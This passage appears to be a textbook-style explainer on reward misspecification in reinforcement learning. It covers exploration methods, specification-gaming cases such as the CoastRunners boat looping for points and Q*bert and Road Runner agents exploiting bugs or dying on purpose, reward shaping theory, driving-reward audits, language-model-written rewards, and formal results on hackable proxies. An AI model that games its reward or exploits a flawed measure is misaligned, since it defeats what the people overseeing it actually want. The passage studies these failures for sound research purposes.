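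### Go-Explore, Agent57 and later results

People can also show the agent where the rewards are. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) combined human demonstrations with the games' rewards. Its agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games and completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, needed no demonstrations. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to a promising one by restoring a saved copy of the game, and explored from there, so it didn't have to survive the same traps by luck on every attempt. A robot working in a real kitchen can't restore an earlier state this way. Go-Explore then trained a network to follow the routes it had found despite small random disturbances. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about nine times the human average.

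In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It trains a range of policies, some mostly to explore and others mostly to collect points, and a *meta-controller* learns which to use as training goes on. Random network distillation supplies part of its exploration bonus. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the benchmark on every game, which is about 42 years of play at normal speed. A DeepMind successor in 2022 needed about 200 times fewer frames.

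Comparing methods with the average human score no longer separates the best ones, and much of the later research on these games has studied how little experience an agent needs. High scores were always possible, and agents needed only better exploration to reach them, but exploration can't help when the score rewards the wrong behavior.

### The boat that would not finish

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that ran in a web browser, not on the Atari. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player was racing.

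The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timed to reach each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

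The learning worked correctly. The lagoon was worth more points than the finish line, so even a perfectly accurate value function would have sent the boat there. Irpan was at first annoyed by OpenAI's post because its point seemed "blindingly obvious", but he later conceded that he knew of no more compelling video of a misspecified reward. He suggests a reward of 1 for finishing within a given time and 0 otherwise. That would match the goal much better, but it would create the same difficulty as in Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent that had never finished a race would have no reward to learn from.

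Clark and Amodei propose having the agent imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish the race, or having people judge its runs. They also suggest that an agent could infer the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games. They warn that this inference could also be wrong. An agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the consequences are much worse.

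### A bug in Q*bert and a death in Road Runner

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, and completes a level when all of them have changed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained programs to play it with an *evolution strategy*, which makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network, has each play a game, and forms the next network from a weighted average of the best. This method directly optimises the final score, which the researchers did not clip.

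One program learned to complete the first level and then jump from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game then failed to move on to the next level, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The human expert in DeepMind's 2013 comparison had scored 18,900. The trick was unreliable, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. The average over all 30 was 263,242, which was not typical of the games where the bug worked or of those where it failed.

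Another program learned to gain points by dying. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the program kept repeating this instead of finishing the level. In the maze game Alien, a program collected an item that made it invincible, then went to the spot where enemies appeared and killed them as they arrived, but it did not respond when the invincibility wore off. Chrabaszcz and colleagues link such behaviour to the unclipped rewards, which led the programs to pursue whatever earned the most points, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. Full scores therefore preserve important differences that clipping can hide, as with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, but they can also exaggerate unimportant ones.

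In Road Runner, the player controls a cartoon bird and scores points for eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had seen. If the bird dies at a precise moment on level 1, it has to repeat part of that level. Level 2 takes agents a long time to master, so they score more by dying on purpose and replaying level 1 than by moving on.

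Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent this. A person watched an agent for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to kill it on level 1, and a network then learned to imitate the blocking. Deaths were rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The network failed to block this, probably because its training examples included nothing like it, and the agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. Correcting mistakes in the training examples cut the rate to a twentieth but did not prevent every death.

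### Whose goal is the score?

Saunders and colleagues call the Road Runner strategy a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse but a very different strategy would be better. An agent that had mastered level 2 would presumably score more by going there, so the agent's learning is much of the problem. In CoastRunners, the lagoon strategy would have outscored ordinary racing however much the agent practised racing. Irpan thinks agents get stuck in poor strategies far more often than they discover clever exploits, and the evolved programs fit that view. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of them dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen, which was bad play even when judged by the score.

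The Q*bert bug is harder to classify. Exploiting it is reward hacking if the intended objective is to clear the levels, but a legitimate discovery if the objective is to get the highest possible score. Irpan says the goal in every game is to maximise the score, which is true by definition for a benchmark, but people who watch these agents usually want to know whether they can play the game.

Atari games already have a score that can serve as a reward, but that doesn't make it the right reward. The designers wrote the scoring for people, who already know that a boat race has a finish line and treat the points as an extra, while a learning program has only the points to learn from. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, where ranking by score alone would have put the boat circling in the lagoon above the people who finished the race.

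## What goes wrong when people write rewards by hand?

Most tasks outside games have no built-in score, so someone has to write the reward function. The simplest choice is to reward only final success, for example with 1 if a robot has stacked a brick and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is usually close to the intended objective, but an untrained agent may never earn it, as in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Reward shaping adds rewards that an untrained agent can earn, but the agent may then keep collecting those and never finish the task.

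Mathewson gives the example of a Sony program that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. The program earned reward for progress around the track. It learned to follow fast opponents, because it could make plenty of progress that way without risking a collision. The team had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

In the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in the book when they give one of their agents a bonus for exploring.

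### A bicycle and a Lego brick

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. It sensed how far the bicycle was leaning and how far the handlebars had turned, and it could twist the handlebars or shift its weight. At first its only reward was a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* that the longest of the agent's first 151 rides was seven metres, but that after an average of about 500 falls it could balance for 1,000 seconds. Rewarding only the outcome was enough because a beginner falls within seconds, so the agent got frequent feedback.

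Riding to a particular place was harder to learn, since a beginner almost never gets there by luck. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) therefore rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On every lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away from it.

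Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, faced both sides of the dilemma in one task. Their simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. When rewarded only for success, agents learned to lift a brick and to stack one already in the gripper, but they made no progress on the whole task.

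The team then added intermediate rewards. On each step the agent received 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked. With these rewards, agents quickly learned to grasp but got no further. The agents completed the task only when the team also added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

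Several earlier versions of this design failed in ways that Popov and colleagues had not expected. Some agents gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others did not stack because they would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. One agent flipped the brick over and left it on the table. The code measured the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick, so turning it upside down counted as lifting it.

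The team also avoided intermediate rewards by starting each attempt at a random point along the route that an already trained controller would take, so that some attempts began just short of success. Agents then learned the task from the success reward alone, in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. However, this method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

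### A bonus that cannot pay for a loop

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might express how close the state is to the goal. For each step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

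A step to higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a step back to lower potential costs one. To see why this is safe, add up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential at the end of a run to 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a run that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0, which has the same effect. The agent can't influence −Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the run started. This shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

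Klassen's slides illustrate this with a bicycle on a short road. Four places lie in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between neighbouring places has a reward of −1, the move into the goal has a reward of +100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first place to the goal takes three moves at −1 and one at +100, for a return of 97. A detour one place forward and one place back lowers the return by 2.

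Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three forward moves between places. Moving forward now gives a reward of 2 and moving back still gives −1, so each detour adds 1 to the total. The safe version assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four places and 9 to the goal. Moving forward still gives 2, but moving back now gives −4, so each detour subtracts 2 from the total, the same as with no bonus.

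| Route | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 detours, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Each value in the last column is 9 higher than the one in the first, which is the goal's potential minus the starting place's potential. Without discounting, the goal's potential doesn't have to be 0, because every run that reaches the goal gains the same amount from it. In the middle column, the plan that earns the most reward never reaches the goal.

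The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, which would make learning easy, but that a designer who knew that function would hardly need to train an agent. A rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal, can still help. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial value estimates of an agent that keeps a table of values. A good potential therefore gives the agent a better initial forecast of reward without changing the goal, but Wiewiora warns that a bad one can slow learning.

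For the same reason, safe shaping can't repair a wrong base reward. The courier robot received 1 for leaving the customer's door, with γ = 0.9, so leaving at once gave a higher return (1) than spending a step handing over the parcel first (0.9). Suppose its designers give the state "at the door, parcel handed over" a potential of 5 and every other state 0. Handing over the parcel now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But when the robot then leaves, it receives 1 − 5 = −4, so the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before. Leaving at once still returns 1. The designers have to change the base reward, and the theorem gives no guidance on how to do that.

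### Rewards for self-driving cars

To keep shaping separate from the base reward, a designer must first decide what the base reward is, which is difficult in driving. A good drive involves arriving, avoiding collisions, obeying the law, saving fuel and keeping passengers comfortable. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators weigh these goals differently. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers handled this in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, relying mostly on correspondence with the researchers because only one of the ten papers fully described its task.

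They proposed eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward function without training an agent. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What Knox and colleagues found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Does it include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly shaped their rewards, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
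| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
| Does it contain a loophole that agents learn? | No disastrous ones, but one car always kept to the centre of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Example: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
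| Does the paper omit part of the task description? | Yes, in 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example of a reasonable-looking reward that wrongly ranks the crashing car higher. The car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash, so a car that crashes after four stretches scores 3, while the parked car scores 0.

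The third check is to work out how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more reward. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, still more than the 0 for staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in six drives. To move it to one in 100,000, the designers would have to raise the penalty for a crash from 50 to about a million.

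Knox and colleagues converted each published reward's break-even point into kilometres per crash. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still break even. Their figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the gap is so large that neither point matters much for the overall finding. The rewards come from research papers, so they don't show what companies use in cars on public roads.

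One defence of mild crash penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to a realistic level as the driving improves. The final reward then still reflects what people want.

### How experts choose rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. These experts write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat.

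To study the consequences, the researchers asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simulated four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the agent to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, which was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

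Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task. Booth and colleagues trace much of this to experts judging how good each situation was in itself, when an agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for a step when the agent is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is never to eat. An agent that stands at the water and drinks all day averages more than 0.8 per step. An agent that eats averages less, because it keeps having to walk back to the water while hungry and thirsty, at 0 per step.

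The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, meaning that it worked better with the algorithm and settings they had chosen than with others. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by how well the trained agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one. This matters most for research that compares algorithms, because a reward tuned on one of them gives it an unfair advantage, but it may not matter to someone who needs only one working agent.

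The experts could have used a reward of 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise. This reward expresses the task exactly, and many algorithms can learn from it in this small world. But people seem strongly tempted to help the agent by rewarding it more often. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants tuning rewards for a simulated moon lander chose frequent rewards over sparse ones.

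Trial and error can improve a reward. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect this is because the designers had noticed and patched them during tuning. They also accept changing a reward when the designer learns something about the objective from the agent's behaviour. But designers can only correct behaviour they have already seen, and a stronger agent may behave differently.

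### Stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when the reward stays the same and the agent improves. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a "true" reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine in total. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, in some cases ten-thousandfold, but also by training them longer, letting them act more precisely or giving them better information.

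In one traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. The true objective includes a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped and the others continue at 30, the average is 27, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

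For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy and the proxy reward jumped. Someone who had tested only smaller networks would have seen no sign of this. The proxies also looked reasonable, because in most cases, including some where the true reward fell, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated across an agent's runs.

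The five cases are not equally convincing. In the COVID simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might object to restrictions without visible cause, but many health officials would call it good policy. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first. Counting the three traffic cases as failures doesn't depend on such a choice of priorities.

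The other four proxies did no harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points as a result, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Because the researchers deliberately chose flawed proxies, the failure of five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. The results do show that a flaw that looks mild can stay hidden until agents improve. Whether any proxy can be safe against unlimited optimisation is a theoretical question.

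Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically, by measuring how far an agent's choices differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they tested did little better than guessing on at least one of five tasks.

### What a list of failures can show

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a catalogue of such failures that they had collected at DeepMind from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. It then had about 60 entries, including the flipped Lego brick, the boat in CoastRunners, and a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

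The entries have several causes. Some designers added careless intermediate rewards, and others described the final outcome incompletely. A complete description of a stacked brick, for instance, must say that it is the right way up and lined up with the brick below, as well as high enough. The sliding robot exploited a flaw in its simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that bugs like this matter outside simulations too, because an agent could also exploit a designer's false assumptions about the real world, such as the assumption that traffic-control software has no security holes.

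They call these behaviours common, but the catalogue can't show how common. Nobody knows how many reward functions people wrote during the same years without incident, so we can't calculate a rate from the 60 cases. Contributors also tend to send in surprising or funny cases and leave out agents that merely fail to learn, which makes reward hacking look more typical of failure than it is. A designer who notices a loophole early and fixes it may never mention it, so the catalogue also misses cases of reward hacking. The survey of driving rewards is much better evidence of frequency, because Knox and colleagues chose the papers without knowing whether their rewards were faulty.

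The catalogue by Krakovna and colleagues shows that such failures occur in many kinds of task, even to people who know the field well, and it gives designers concrete mistakes to check for. But some entries leave out details. For example, the catalogue presents the height of the brick's bottom face as the objective set for the robot arm. Popov and colleagues describe it as a programming mistake in one of several intermediate rewards, which they corrected.

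### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for this trial and error. The best-known system, Eureka, gives a model a description of the task and the simulation's source code, and the model writes several candidate reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a separate agent on each candidate and keeps the candidate whose agent does best. It then gives the model a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model revises it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one such round for a robot arm that has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards that all ran without errors, but the success rates of the agents trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

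Agents trained on rewards found this way typically score much higher than agents trained on rewards people write, and many variants of the method have followed. REvolve, from 2025, keeps a population of candidate rewards and has people compare the resulting behaviour. CARD, from the same year, saves training time by first checking whether a new reward ranks earlier successful runs above failed ones. RDA, from 2026, uses a model that can interpret images, instead of a benchmark score, to judge from video frames whether the agent completed the task.

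*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods under equal training budgets, on simulated tasks that range from pushing objects to controlling humanoid robots. REvolve did best overall, and no other method was consistently ahead of the rest. The researchers switched on 30 design features separately, and only four clearly helped, such as keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training. Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of the reward's terms and seldom changed the terms themselves. The researchers also built a new method by adding a few simple features to RDA. It beat every earlier method except REvolve without using the benchmark score, and when they let it select rewards by that score, it beat REvolve too.

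Eureka and most of its successors need that score to choose the best candidate, so someone must already have written a program that measures success. The language model finds a reward that is easier to learn from, which addresses one half of the designer's dilemma. If the measure of success is itself a poor proxy, a more effective search will find rewards that exploit it.

Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it moved as they expected. Their ratings of completion agreed well with the benchmark on simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid agents reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Two raters are very few, and both worked on the study, but a further test supports them.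 The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained agents, so the fault was in the benchmark's own reward.

In another simulation, a robot had to scratch a patient's itching arm. One agent scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

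## Can a reward function express any goal, and can a proxy be safe?

More careful designers might have avoided many of the failures in driving, traffic and robotics by writing a better reward, if one exists. Theorists have studied whether every goal has a matching reward function, and whether a rough match can still be safe to optimise.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed what researchers now call the *reward hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, as quoted in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If so, a designer can in principle turn any goal into a reward function, even a goal with several parts, such as driving quickly and safely.

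Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes the stronger hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats, for example, needs to see well, climb and remember where it buried its nuts. On this view, a powerful enough trial-and-error learner could become generally intelligent without anyone designing each ability separately.

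Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that reward maximisation doesn't explain many of these abilities. He compares the idea to radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour through reinforcement, and to the economist's picture of people as maximisers of gain. The claim that reward maximisation explains these abilities is also hard to test. Almost any ability helps an animal get something it needs, so finding the ability doesn't show that maximising reward produced it. AlphaZero is better evidence because it mastered its games from their results alone, but people had supplied the rules, the search method and the reward.

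Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that the reward hypothesis does not explain where an agent's rewards come from. This gap matters to designers even if "Reward is enough" is right, because many different rewards might produce an intelligent agent, and designers would still have to find one that makes it do what they want.

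### A task that no simple reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the reward hypothesis for the kind of reward that most reinforcement learning uses. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and ignores everything that happened earlier. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through such a reward. Alice could define the task in three ways:

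- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set should earn the highest possible return, and every other policy should earn less.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and the returns should follow that order.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is one particular sequence of states and actions. Alice might prefer runs that reach the goal safely within 30 steps, for example.

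Abel and colleagues proved that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. A dog walk illustrates one of their examples, which has two states and two actions. A robot walks a dog every morning and evening, either through the park or along the river. The owner wants the day's two walks to take different routes, in either order. The state is just the time of day. Let the rewards be *a* for the park in the morning, *b* for the river in the morning, *c* for the park in the evening and *d* for the river in the evening.

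| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Reward per day | With *a* = *d* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | River | Yes | *a* + *d* | 2 |
| River | Park | Yes | *b* + *c* | 0 |
| Park | Park | No | *a* + *c* | 1 |
| River | River | No | *b* + *d* | 1 |

The two acceptable routines together earn *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The owner therefore can't pick numbers that make each acceptable routine earn more than each unacceptable one. Discounting multiplies the evening rewards by γ, but the argument still holds. In the attempt shown in the last column, one acceptable routine earns the most of the four and the other earns the least.

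That attempt works for an owner who is happy with a single fixed routine, because it makes "park, then river" the only best policy. The result matters to a designer who wants the agent to choose freely among acceptable behaviours, or who wants the reward to also rank imperfect behaviours correctly.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that, given a task and an environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But it needs a complete description of the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working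 in both.

### Adding memory

The dog owner can solve the problem by including the morning's route in the evening state. The reward for the evening walk can then be 1 for both acceptable routines (park then river, or river then park) and 0 for the others. The same method works for a robot that should always move in one direction, whichever it chooses. No Markov reward can express that task if the state is only the robot's position, but one can if the state also records the robot's first move.

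Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general version. Suppose a number u(h) measures how good a whole history h is, and the agent then experiences one more step t. The reward for that step can be the change in the measure:

r = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If an editor would rate an unfinished story 6 before the next paragraph is added and 7 after, the reward for that paragraph is 1. The rewards for all the paragraphs add up to the final rating minus the initial one.

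This reward may require the agent to remember everything. After 30 days of dog walks with two either-or choices a day, there are 2⁶⁰ possible histories, more than a billion billion, and a learner would hardly ever see the same one twice. Memory lets a reward express more goals, but the designer must still be able to say how good each history is.

### Five conditions on goals

Bowling and colleagues also worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to possible histories. The first four conditions, or axioms, that these preferences must meet come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In the table, A, B and C are gambles.

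| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Being both just and merciful, with no way to compare the two |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than one between B and C | Maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit |
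| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any increase in the risk of death, whatever the benefit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Taking a different route in the evening |

In terms of u, the fifth axiom requires that for every step t there is a factor γ(t) such that

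u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor can shrink a preference but can't reverse it. The dog owner's preference does reverse, since the river is better after a morning in the park and worse after a morning by the river. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, ranks every gamble the same way. They also published a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

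The independence axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a firm wants its self-driving taxi to carry as many passengers as possible, as long as delays average at most 10 minutes a day. Plan A carries 8 passengers a day with 10 minutes of delay, plan B carries 12 with 15 minutes, and plan C carries 4 with none. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm flips a coin each morning and uses C instead of the chosen plan if it lands heads. A then averages 6 passengers and 5 minutes of delay a day, while B averages 8 passengers and 7.5 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B.

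A fixed penalty for each minute of delay doesn't reproduce this goal. The firm does best by running B on two days out of three and C on the third, which averages 9.3 passengers and exactly 10 minutes of delay. The taxi gets the most reward by running B every day if the penalty per minute is below 8/15 of a passenger, and by running C every day if it is above. At exactly 8/15, every mixture of B and C gets the same reward, including B every day, so no fixed penalty makes the firm's best plan the only optimal one.

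Goals that involve risk cause similar trouble. In one example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. A designer who cares enough about a steady total wants the agent to add the other number, so that the total is always 1. A policy that can't see the first number can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom, and recording the first number in the state fixes it.

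Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows that the hypothesis holds for many goals but fails for some reasonable ones. For open-ended tasks, completeness is probably the most demanding axiom. Someone who can't decide between an honest letter of condolence and a kinder, vaguer one has no preference for a reward to express, so any reward would impose one. Even someone whose preferences satisfy all five axioms can't list those preferences for every possible history, so designers use proxies.

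### Hackable proxies

A proxy can differ from the intended objective in many ways. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such differences are harmless. They write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A true reward R₁ and a proxy R₂ are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

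J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, which means that a policy change that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return.

The paper's first example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen, the one room it ignores, is worth no more than either room it rewards. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Small changes in the true values can matter too. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy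 is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

### Why two rewards almost always disagree

This robot has only eight possible plans. Most learning agents can also choose actions with some probability, which gives them infinitely many policies, and Skalse and colleagues show that the harmless proxies then disappear. Their proof relies on the fact that expected return is a simple weighted sum:

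J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy affects its return only through these visit counts. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and doubling a change in the counts doubles the change in return.

Suppose a household robot cleans the kitchen each morning with probability x and vacuums each evening with probability y. Each policy is a point in a square, from (0, 0) for a robot that does neither job to (1, 1) for one that always does both. The family values the two jobs equally, so the true return per day is x + y. The proxy counts kitchen cleaning twice as much as vacuuming, so its return is 2x + y.

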